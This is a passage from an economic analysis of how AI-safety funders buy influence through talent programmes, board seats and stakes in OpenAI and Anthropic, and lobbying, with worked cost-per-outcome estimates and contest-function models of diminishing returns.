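BlueDot Impact works on a larger scale. It reports training over 7,000 people through free courses in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, with "hundreds" of graduates now at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, that is 3% to 13% of the people trained. This is an average, again without a comparison group, and some may have been heading for these jobs anyway. A course place can't cost much, but helping someone move into the field can. BlueDot Impact also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000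 to people who leave their jobs to make that move, so one large grant could cost as much as several MATS places.

The Horizon Fellowship, which places technology specialists in American policy jobs, is closer to influence spending than either. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audits 17 programmes, including Horizon, MATS and BlueDot Impact. None publishes a comparison group or follows up rejected applicants, and only one publishes a full cost per outcome. Estimating Horizon's marginal cost per career change would require both full costs and a comparison with people who didn't take part. Fellows may well reach influential offices, but those offices might otherwise have hired someone with similar views.

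AI Safety Camp is a part-time research programme. In an outside evaluation, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, based on participants' own views of what they would have done otherwise. The rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%, if nobody who ignored the survey changed career because of the camp. The organisers proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Assuming 100 participants a year, the average cost per new researcher would be $6,000 to $60,000 at the main estimate and $37,000 to $187,000 at the conservative one.

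Career changes can also fail to happen after a programme has counted them. HIP, a career programme for professionals, removed a small number of career changes from its results in 2025 because they had never happened.

### Mentors, places and jobs

A shortage of interested people doesn't seem to limit MATS. In *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer programme and that it made about 120 offers. Many applicants were surely unsuitable, but about 600 reached the final stage in the empirical track. Twenty extra places would probably go to people nearly as good as the current fellows.

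Mentors are harder to add. The programme has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so another 100 fellows would need about 80 more at the same ratio. Most of these would be experienced researchers with other work to do. In terms of Sempere and Trammell's model, money can replace recruiters only up to a point. Former fellows can become mentors, which would raise the limit, but this takes years.

A shortage of jobs would be more serious. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, they cited better skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Better skills are useful even if the number of jobs is fixed, but a stronger résumé mostly helps someone get a job ahead of another candidate, and the field gains nothing if that candidate would have done the job equally well.

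MATS itself treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Mentors rank the applicants they review and put some on a waiting list, so a better test would compare the careers of people just above the cut-off with those of people just below it. This would show how much a place in the programme changes careers, but not how it affects the people who lose jobs to fellows.

### One builder at $100,000 a year

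Suppose one community builder costs $100,000 a year, the figure Cook and Corlouer use, and ten people a year start careers in AI policy after meeting the builder. Suppose also that one in ten of them eventually reaches an influential post, meaning a job with a real say over what a government or AI company does. Each $100,000 spent on the builder then puts one person in such a post. The other numbers are invented, but they help show which assumptions matter.

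| Change | Influential posts per year | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $100,000 |
| Each recruit leads to one further recruit in total | 2 | $50,000 |
| Half of the posts would have gone to someone equally good | 0.5 | $200,000 |
| The two best recruits would have come anyway | 0.3 | $333,000 |
| Recruits take six years to reach a post, and influence loses 20% of its value each year | 0.26 | $381,000 |

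The row for the two best recruits assumes that each has a 35% chance of reaching an influential post, while the other eight have less than 4% each. These two would have joined without the builder, and they account for 70% of the expected posts. An evaluator who only counted recruits would miss this, credit the builder with 80% of the recruits, and underestimate the cost at $125,000. The best recruits are quite likely to be the ones who would have joined anyway, since the most capable and motivated people are also the most likely to find the field on their own.

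If everything in the table happens at once, each post costs about $1.3m. That may still be worth paying for one official who can change a law, but it is nearly thirteen times the estimate based on the builder's salary.

Most of these changes make community building more expensive at any budget without making its returns diminish, but a shortage of mentors does make them diminish. Suppose the field has enough mentors for 60 new people a year and nobody reaches an influential post without a mentor. Six builders would then get six people into such posts, and ten builders would also get only six. The last four builders add nothing, but the average cost with ten is $167,000 per post, which still looks respectable.

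Falling quality has a more gradual effect. Suppose each builder still finds ten recruits, but the share who reach influential posts falls by a fifth each time the number of builders doubles. Recruits from ten builders then fill 4.8 posts, at an average cost of $210,000 per post. The tenth builder adds a third of a post, at a cost of about $300,000 per post. The returns exponent is 0.68.

For the exponent to be as low as Cook's 0.2, the share would have to fall by 43% each time the number of builders doubled, from 1.6% with ten builders to 0.04% with a thousand. Such a steep fall is hard to believe while there are several good applicants for every place, but it could happen if builders kept recruiting after the field had run out of mentors and jobs.

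## Investment, board seats and other direct engagement with AI companies

A funder who can't find more mentors or jobs for new recruits can still engage directly with AI companies. This usually costs much more, and it can buy a specific right, such as a vote or early access to information.

| What the funder pays for | What the funder gets | How the funder can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| A grant with a board seat | A vote on the board and access to the company's plans | The term ends, other directors outvote the funder, or the board loses its authority |
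| An early investment | Shares, contact with the founders and sometimes a board seat | Later investors dilute the shares, or the founders keep control through special shares |
| Shares in a listed company | Votes at shareholder meetings | Somebody else holds a permanent majority |
| Outside evaluation | Knowledge of what the company's models can do, sometimes before release | The company withdraws access |

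A funder can pay the salaries of outside evaluators so that they don't depend on the company they are testing. But evaluators can only report a danger, and the company still decides whether to release the model unless a law or contract limits that choice.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30m grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, at $10m a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

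The partnership mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, because OpenAI might have far more influence over advanced AI than any organisation that only worked on reducing risks. A little over two years after its founding, OpenAI listed only four directors, including Karnofsky, so he had a quarter of the votes.

The seat was expensive by the standards of the time. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) reports that the institute, which does technical safety research, received $3.75m over three years, an eighth of the $30m granted to OpenAI. By Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the OpenAI grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He also argued that OpenAI didn't need the money and mainly gained the endorsement of a funder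 known for worrying about AI risk. If so, Open Philanthropy gave more than $30m for the seat, because it also lent OpenAI its reputation.

There is little public evidence of what the seat achieved. Board discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't see when a director talks the others out of a bad idea. Open Philanthropy had planned to decide on renewal based on whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Both are hard to establish, even for a board member.

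Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), they then offered the job, or a merger, to Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, who declined both. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board could legally replace the chief executive but could not make the staff work for someone else, and a funder who had paid for every seat would have had the same problem.

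### The early investors in Anthropic

Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124m Series A, an early round of investment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned that AI could threaten humanity, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also took part. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Tallinn and Amodei became close through the effective altruism community. In this case, community building helped make direct engagement possible.

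Tallinn, who had put more than $100m into over 100 start-ups, told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn’t care". According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he has also said that he invests in AI companies to be present and talk to people.

This kind of access does not amount to control. When an interviewer asked Tallinn whether he goes to Anthropic and tells Amodei to stop, he said he doesn't try because it wouldn't work. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and complained about people who worry in private but avoid doing anything about it in public.

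Other investors had even less say. The cryptocurrency company FTX paid $500m for non-voting shares in Anthropic's 2022 funding round, which raised $580m in total. FTX then went bankrupt, and in 2024 its estate sold the stake of roughly 8% to institutional investors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a reported price of $884m, which may cover only part of the stake. Any influence FTX's founders had hoped to gain from the stake went to buyers with no particular interest in safety.

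A large investor could still get a seat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Anthropic announced that a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital had joined the board in connection with a new funding round. But at the end of that round, Anthropic also created a special class of shares and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust now has the right to elect a majority of the board.

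Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the rest of the structure Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing in November 2026. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and issuing new stock can't dilute that vote. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they own. Most of Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, although the two companies own nearly 15% and around 13% of Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The founders own about 10% between them, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

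Amazon and Google have additional leverage over Anthropic because they supply much of the computing power it depends on, and a philanthropic funder has nothing similar to offer.

An outside investor is unlikely to gain much by waiting for the founders to leave. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of them remain, but the trust keeps its power to choose most directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) also describes how the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders could therefore replace only part of it at a time.

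The early investors may have influenced Anthropic mostly by choosing whom to back. In 2026 the company refused to drop its bans on the US Defense Department using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and ended up in court over it. The refusal didn't require an investor vote. But Dubach also notes that Anthropic replaced its flagship safety pledge with a non-binding framework, and investors who had relied on the founders' values had no vote to stop the change.

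### The price of 1% of Anthropic

The table shows what 1% of the company would have cost at successive valuations, and what share $100m would have bought. Cook and Corlouer give $100m as the yearly cost of a stake in an AI company.

| Date | Value of the company | Price of 1% | Share for $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $623m | $6.2m | 16% |
| March 2025 | $61.5bn | $615m | 0.16% |
| September 2025 | $183bn | $1.8bn | 0.055% |
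| February 2026 | $380bn | $3.8bn | 0.026% |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $9.7bn | 0.010% |
| November 2026, at the listing price | $1.5tn | $15bn | 0.007% |
| November 2026, after the first day of trading | nearly $1.8tn | $18bn | 0.006% |

The first three valuations come from Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), the fourth from Dubach and the fifth from Fortune (2026). *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the value at the listing price of $83 a share, and Mint gives the value after a day's trading.

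Two of these figures are uncertain. The data firm PitchBook puts the 2021 valuation at about $461m, so 1% would have cost $4.6m. The value at the listing price depends on whether it includes employees' stock options. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) uses a value of $1.4tn and reports that investors paid $81.3bn for about 5.8% of the company, or $14bn for each 1%. Either way, the price of 1% rose more than 2,000-fold in five and a half years, and almost fourfold between February and November 2026.

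### Why the rise is not evidence of diminishing returns

The last column compares the same $100m at different dates, so although the figures nearly level off, they don't show diminishing returns to spending. That would require comparing different amounts of money at the same date.

On the day of the listing, every buyer paid $83 a share. Someone who spent ten times as much got ten times as many shares, so the returns exponent for shares was 1. A very large buyer would push the price up, which would lower the exponent slightly. If buying a 2% stake instead of 1% raised the average price by 10%, the buyer would spend 2.2 times as much for twice the stake, and the exponent would be 0.88.

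Fitting a single curve to investments from different dates gives absurd results. Investors got about 20% of Anthropic for $124m in 2021 and about 7% for $65bn in May 2026. Those two points give an exponent of −0.17, which would mean that spending more buys a smaller stake. In Cook and Corlouer's equation, price increases caused by other investors' demand belong in the competition factor, not in η.

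The rise in the price of a stake also overstates how much more expensive influence has become, because Anthropic matters more than it did. Suppose the company accounted for 0.1% of the world's most advanced AI development in 2021 and 20% in 2026. A 1% stake would then cover 200 times as much of that development as before, so the price per unit of development would have risen about 12-fold rather than 2,400-fold. These percentages are invented, but some adjustment of this kind is clearly necessary.

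Buying shares also brings little influence. According to the listing documents, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, so a funder who wants to win votes gains little more from owning 10% of the company than from owning 1%. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share. It then follows the split among the public's votes, so a shareholder's ballots would matter. Returns to buying votes are close to zero from the first dollar, which leaves them almost no room to diminish.

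A bigger stake might still get a funder more meetings with the founders. At current prices, the founders' attention is all most safety-minded investors can hope to gain, and there is no good evidence on how it grows with the size of a stake.

### People inside the companies

Employees have a kind of influence that investors can't buy, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. Anthropic has partly written this influence into its rules. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a class of shares that gives employees votes on limited matters but no claim on profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That could help or harm safety, depending on what the employees want.

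In July 2026, AI company employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the essay urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would match the promise, according to a September 2026 ANI report.

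The companies have been more willing to accept evaluators than to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's listing documents that it will accept the evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further, promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Admitting evaluators is much less of a burden for a company than delaying a model, so that promise will be tested when keeping it requires a delay that loses Anthropic customers.

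It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to this. The similar titles suggest a connection, but Amodei had worried about AI risk for years before the letter. Anthropic had other reasons to make promises, including growing public hostility to AI and a lawsuit from advocacy groups.

Community builders can claim an even smaller share of the credit. Some of BlueDot Impact's graduates work at AI companies, so some funded recruits were in a position to press their employers. As an invented example, suppose that 200 employees sign a letter, raising the chance of a useful commitment by ten percentage points. Forty of them came through funded programmes, but half of those would have joined an AI company anyway. The programmes then added 20 of the 200 signatures.

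Sharing the credit equally gives the programmes one percentage point. If 180 signatures would have worked just as well, the programmes deserve no credit. If the 20 include the person who had the idea and persuaded the others, the programmes may deserve nearly all ten points. Besides the list of signatories, an evaluator would need to know who organised the letter, why the executives responded, and what the organisers would have done without the programmes.

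An insider's influence can also fade while they stay in the job. Employees whose savings are in company stock lose money if the company slows down. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. Quitting removes this conflict but also ends the employee's say within the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, got a lot of attention when he left in September with public accusations against both, but he no longer has a say in what either company does.

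### Community building compared with direct engagement

| | Community building | Direct engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $100,000 a year for a builder, and perhaps $1.3m for each influential post | $30m for a seat at OpenAI in 2017, or $15bn for 1% of Anthropic in 2026, though investors may get their money back |
| Delay | Often several years | Weeks or months |
| Durability | Potentially a whole career, if the person stays in the field and keeps the same views | A fixed term for a seat; shares last, but the influence they carry can shrink |
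| Reversibility | A funder can stop recruiting but can't recall the recruits | A funder can leave the board or sell the shares but can't undo any help to the company |
| Size of effect | Usually small for each person, very large for a few | Often close to zero, but large if a seat decides an important vote |

In the earlier example where every adjustment happens at once, including a six-year delay, putting one person in an influential post costs $1.3m. At that price, $30m would fill about 23 posts. If each person stayed for ten years, the funder would get 230 years of work, compared with three years on OpenAI's board. To match that, a year on the board would have to be worth about 77 years in such a post. That is believable if the board decides during those three years whether to release a dangerous system and the funder's vote could change the result, but much harder to believe if no such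 decision comes up.

The best argument for direct engagement is that it can have an effect sooner. If the most important decisions will come within two years, a student who needs six years to reach an influential post will miss them, while a company director can raise an objection at the next board meeting. Community builders can shorten the delay by recruiting experienced people, but these recruits are scarcer and cost more.

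An investment may also return the money, because the funder still owns the shares at the end of the year. Cook and Corlouer's figure of $100m a year, which would pay for a thousand community builders, therefore overstates the cost of a stake. If the shares are expected to earn three percentage points less than the funder's other investments, holding $100m of them costs about $3m a year, or as much as thirty builders. If they are expected to earn the same, the stake has no expected cost, though putting so much money in one company adds risk.

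Tallinn did far better than that. Forbes estimates that he put about $60m into Anthropic and that his holding, now about 1.15% of the company, was worth $15.6bn at the listing price, about 260 times what he invested. He couldn't sell immediately, and the shares have fallen since the first day of trading, but even a small part of the holding could eventually fund a great deal of community building. This is the best outcome from more than a hundred start-ups, though, so a funder shouldn't expect a similar return from the next one. Getting rich from a company also gives a shareholder a reason to want it to grow.

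The most serious objection to investing is that it may speed up AI development. Amodei wrote in his September essay that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, the harm from an investment that brings those capabilities forward by a few months could outweigh the benefit of having a friendly shareholder.

Tallinn answers that his money displaces other people's. If a company can raise all the money it wants anyway, a careful investor takes the place of a careless one without speeding the company up. Defenders of the OpenAI grant similarly argue that without it, OpenAI would have looked for its next investors sooner. Critics reply that OpenAI might then have had to accept worse terms, which could have slowed it down. The displacement argument is more convincing for Anthropic's listing in 2026, when investors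 competed for shares, than for a new company in 2021 with few backers. But the early rounds are also when an investor can afford a meaningful stake, so an investor is most likely to speed a company up when influence over it costs the least.

If an investor buys shares that someone else would have bought, the investment does good only if the investor behaves differently from that other buyer. If neither would have any control over the company, the difference may amount to a few conversations.

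Tallinn called backing a company like Anthropic both great for safety and a form of proliferation. Anthropic's supporters hope that its safety practices will spread to its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators and might have written such frameworks anyway.

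Community building can speed up AI development too, since a recruit who joins an AI company to work on safety may improve its products instead. A funder can reduce this risk by training people for government or outside evaluation, but money invested in a funding round goes to the company whatever the investor intended.

For a funder with $100m in late 2026, buying a stake in Anthropic is a poor way to gain influence. The $100m would buy less than a hundredth of 1% of the company and a vote that would almost never change a decision. The same money would pay for outside evaluators or, if there were enough mentors and jobs, several years of recruiting. If a capable group of researchers starts a new company, $100m might still buy a board seat there. The funder would then have to believe that the seat is worth more than the time lost by adding another competitor to the race.

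## Lobbying policymakers against opponents who also spend

A funder who can't outvote a company's founders can ask legislators to regulate the company. The company can then hire its own lobbyists, so how much influence a dollar of lobbying buys depends on how much the other side spends.

### The contest function

Economists often model such fights with a formula named after the economist Gordon Tullock. If one side spends x and its opponents spend y, the first side wins with probability

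p = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. At r = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever it spends. At r = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. At a very high r, the bigger spender almost always wins, much as in a pass-or-fail vote.

Taking logarithms gives

ln p = r ln x − ln(x^r + y^r).

When x rises by 1%, the first term adds r% to p and the second takes away rp%. The returns exponent is therefore

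ε = r(1 − p).

Suppose that r = 1 and opponents spend $50m to block an AI safety bill.

| Safety groups spend | Chance of passing the bill | ε | Chance if they double their spending | Gain from the next $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 2% | 0.98 | 3.8% | 1.9 points |
| $50m | 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 points |
| $950m | 95% | 0.05 | 97% | 0.005 points |

Returns are nearly constant for a side with a tiny share of the spending and close to zero for a side that accounts for nearly all of it. But nearly constant returns can still be low. If the opponents spent $500m, ε for the group with $1m would rise to 0.998, but its next $1m would add only 0.2 points.

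At r = 1, Cook's exponent of 0.2 fits only a side that already has an 80% chance of winning. Few safety groups are in that position. For a heavily outspent side, ε is close to r, so an exponent of 0.2 would mean money has little effect on who wins.

### When both sides spend more

If safety groups and their opponents each spend $50m, and the safety groups then raise their spending to $100m, the safety groups' chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. If their opponents do the same, the chance falls back to 50%, and the two sides have spent another $100m between them without changing the odds. Each side may still have been right to spend the money, because staying at $50m while the other side doubled would have cut its chance to 33%.

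Joint returns may be a little better than that in practice. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews models in which lobbyists give expert information to policymakers who lack the time or staff to gather it. If both sides employ good analysts, the result could be a better law, even if neither side becomes more likely to win.

Opponents' reactions also change the returns to a single side. Suppose that blocking the bill is worth $400m to AI companies, and that they respond to the safety groups' spending with whatever budget maximises their expected profit. Writing V for the $400m, the companies choose y to maximise

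V × y/(x + y) − y.

Their last dollar earns exactly one dollar when x + y = √(Vx). The safety groups' chance of winning is then

p = x/(x + y) = √(x/V).

| Safety groups spend | Companies respond with | Chance of passing the bill |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | $19m | 5% |
| $4m | $36m | 10% |
| $25m | $75m | 25% |
| $100m | $100m | 50% |

In this model, ε is 0.5 at every budget in the table. If the companies had kept their budget at $19m, the safety groups would have raised their chance to 17% instead of 10% by increasing their own budget from $1m to $4m. An outspent funder should therefore expect nearly constant returns only if its opponents don't notice its extra spending or don't care about it.

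### The puzzle of small political budgets

Tullock asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then cost about $200m, while government spending and regulation worth hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003, *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*). In the 2000 elections, candidates and parties raised about $3bn, while the federal government spent $2tn that year.

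For example, they cite an estimate that $192,000 of campaign contributions in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5bn to sugar producers over five years. In an ordinary market, such a high return would attract far more money.

But a tiny budget with an enormous average return can be exactly what a sensible spender chooses. The marginal return is ε times the average return, so a spender who stops when the last dollar adds one dollar of value gets 1/ε on average, as in Cunningham's algebra for AI agents. Turned round, the ratio of expenditure, E, to value gained, V, equals the returns exponent:

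E/V = ε.

At ε = 0.01, a spender gets an average return of $100 per dollar spent but would lose money on any further spending.

For sugar, the ratio is about 0.00004, a very low figure that the vote makes more plausible. The estimate implies that the subsidy would have lost by 203 votes to 210 without the contributions, and it won by 267 to 146. The industry gained 64 votes at about $3,000 each, although four would have been enough. On these figures, $12,000 would have saved the subsidy and the other $180,000 did not change the outcome, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

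The same rule applies to contests. At r = 1, two evenly matched opponents each have ε = 0.5 and half a chance of winning, so each should spend a quarter of what winning is worth. Two industries fighting over a policy worth $1bn to each would spend $250m apiece. If they spend $2.5m apiece, the contest function implies that r is only 0.01.

### Other explanations for small budgets

Steeply diminishing returns are only one way to explain the puzzle, and the explanations differ in what they imply for the next dollar.

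| Explanation | Average return | Return to the whole side from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish steeply | High | About one dollar |
| Companies free-ride on each other's lobbying | High | Much more than one dollar |
| Legal limits hold spending down | High | Much more than one dollar |
| Money matters little | Low, once the analyst subtracts what would have happened anyway | Low |

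Free-riding can make the exponent ε look far too low. If ten equal companies share the benefit of a policy, each stops spending when its last dollar earns it one dollar, even though that dollar earns the industry ten. The industry's ratio of expenditure to value is then ε/10, so an industry that spends 2% of what it gains would have an ε of 0.2, not 0.02. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem, so the correction is probably smaller.

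Legal limits are a weak explanation for low political spending. Interest groups give to candidates through political action committees (PACs), and Ansolabehere and colleagues found that only 4% of PAC contributions were at or near the limit of $10,000 per candidate. The average contribution was $1,700, and 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC. American law also doesn't cap lobbying budgets.

Other evidence also suggests that money matters little, at least for legislators' votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected.

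They also studied votes in the House from 1978 to 1994 on bills that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby. An extra $60,000 from companies moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while a change in the seat's party moved it by more than 30. This small effect vanished when they compared each member only with their own record in other years. They concluded that most people give to politics, as to charity, because they care about it, and don't expect a personal return.

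This evidence concerns contributions, though, and floor votes are the most visible decisions legislators make. A lobbyist who rewrites a clause in committee may have more influence there than any contributor has over the final vote.

### What lobbying studies have measured

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) gives the best-known estimate of the return to lobbying itself. It uses audited corporate tax disclosures to study a tax holiday that Congress created in 2004. For one year, multinational companies could bring foreign earnings into the United States at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*, 93 companies spent $283m on lobbying and saved more than $62bn in tax, or about $220 for each dollar spent.

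The return of $220 per dollar is an average, calculated as if lobbying produced the entire tax saving. If lobbying raised the chance of the tax holiday by ten percentage points, the expected return was $22 per dollar, and if it raised the chance by one point, $2.20. The study also began with a law that passed, so it leaves out companies that lobbied for a tax break and got nothing.

Companies that spent more than $1m did slightly better, getting about $243 per dollar, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009). This may reflect company size rather than increasing returns to lobbying. Alexander and colleagues also found that a company's industry and size best predicted how much it brought home, and large companies had more foreign earnings to bring back, whatever they spent on lobbying. The newspaper also reports that about 840 companies used the tax break, nine times as many as the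 93 in the lobbying total, so many could have been free-riding on others' lobbying.

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, both the 45 that became law and those that failed. She tracked policies rather than bills because a policy in a failed bill can still pass as part of another. For example, a solar tax credit from a failed energy bill became law as part of the financial industry bailout.

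Kang estimates that a group lobbying alone would need at least $3m to change a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. On average, all lobbying together changed that chance by only 0.05 points. Opposing lobbies cancelled out a fifth of the direct effects, so most of the money in her data was not spent on evenly matched fights.

Lobbying could still be profitable, because an average policy was worth more than $500m to a group. At that value, a change of 1.2 percentage points is worth at least $6m, twice its cost. Kang estimates average returns of 137% to 152%, far below the 22,000% return on lobbying for the tax holiday.

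Kang assumes that groups spend until the marginal return is one dollar per dollar spent, because lobbying reports give each group's total spending but not how much it spent on each policy. Under that assumption, the expenditure-to-value rule turns her average returns into an exponent of about 0.4 if the percentages measure profit on top of the money spent, or about 0.7 if they also include that money, both well above 0.2.

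Her data also leave out policies that nobody introduced. Kang notes that the mere presence of powerful lobbies may keep some proposals off the agenda, in which case her results miss the most successful lobbying.

One study does report how returns change as spending rises, using lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill, part of the failed campaign for a cap-and-trade law. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Returns diminished for both supporters and opponents, but companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. If the same is true of AI, safety groups would need to outspend companies to have an even chance.

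*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 randomly selected policy issues over four years. It found no meaningful relationship between money spent and success, according to cainhillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*. This is stronger evidence than a single tax break, but it doesn't establish that the next dollar is worthless, because in an evenly matched contest each side has a 50% chance of winning whether both spend $1m or both spend $100m.

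Groups also choose when to lobby and on which issues. This makes lobbying look more effective than it is when they back issues that are already gaining support, and less effective when they spend most while they are in trouble.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company spends more on a bill that is in trouble. It spends $1m on one bill and raises its chance of success from 80% to 85%, then spends $10m on the troubled bill and raises its chance from 30% to 50%. The larger budget achieved four times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.6. Someone who compared only budgets and results would conclude that spending ten times as much lowers the chance of success.

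A lobbying campaign's goal and the breadth of the issue may matter more than its budget. cainhillier summarises research by Mahoney in which 81% of American lobbyists defending the status quo reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. Lobbyists fully achieved their goals 60% of the time on niche issues but only 7% of the time on issues that affected the whole system. These figures are self-reported, and at least some of the results come from only 65 cases, but they suggest that lobbying for a broad new AI law would be difficult.

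cainhillier prefers a theory of lobbying as a subsidy. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and supply the research and draft text that those legislators' staff can't produce. On that view, returns are good while sympathetic offices are short of help and fall once they have enough. Further growth then depends on voters electing more sympathetic legislators.

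### What AI companies and safety groups spend

AI companies' lobbying budgets are growing quickly from a low base.

| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9m |
| Apple | $3.1m |
| Nvidia | $2.15m |
| Anthropic | $2.11m |
| OpenAI | $1.53m |

The Meta figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the Apple figure comes from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. The other three come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

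Those three add up to $5.79m. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight, gives about $7.5m for the same companies and quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference between the totals to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's.

Most of the growth comes from companies that spent little on lobbying in Washington until recently. Anthropic spent $1.6m in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $1.97m in the second (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta's budget has barely changed, since it had already spent $5.8m in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

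These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, including taxes, trade and children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports a broader figure for AI, almost $130m paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025.

Even so, AI companies spend little on lobbying compared with what they could lose. Anthropic spent about $5.7m in the first nine months of 2026 and was worth $1.5tn when it listed. If a strict law would cost it just 1% of that value, or $15bn, and its lobbying were certain to prevent the law, the ratio of expenditure to value would be 0.0004. Anthropic probably spends so little because it doesn't expect lobbyists to make that much difference, or because it relies on other methods, such as its executives' own access to officials. A less likely explanation is that returns to lobbying collapse almost immediately.

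It is also hard to tell how much of this money opposes regulation, because lobbying reports list topics rather than positions. A company that lobbies on safety standards may want stricter or weaker ones. Anthropic's lobbying covered export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

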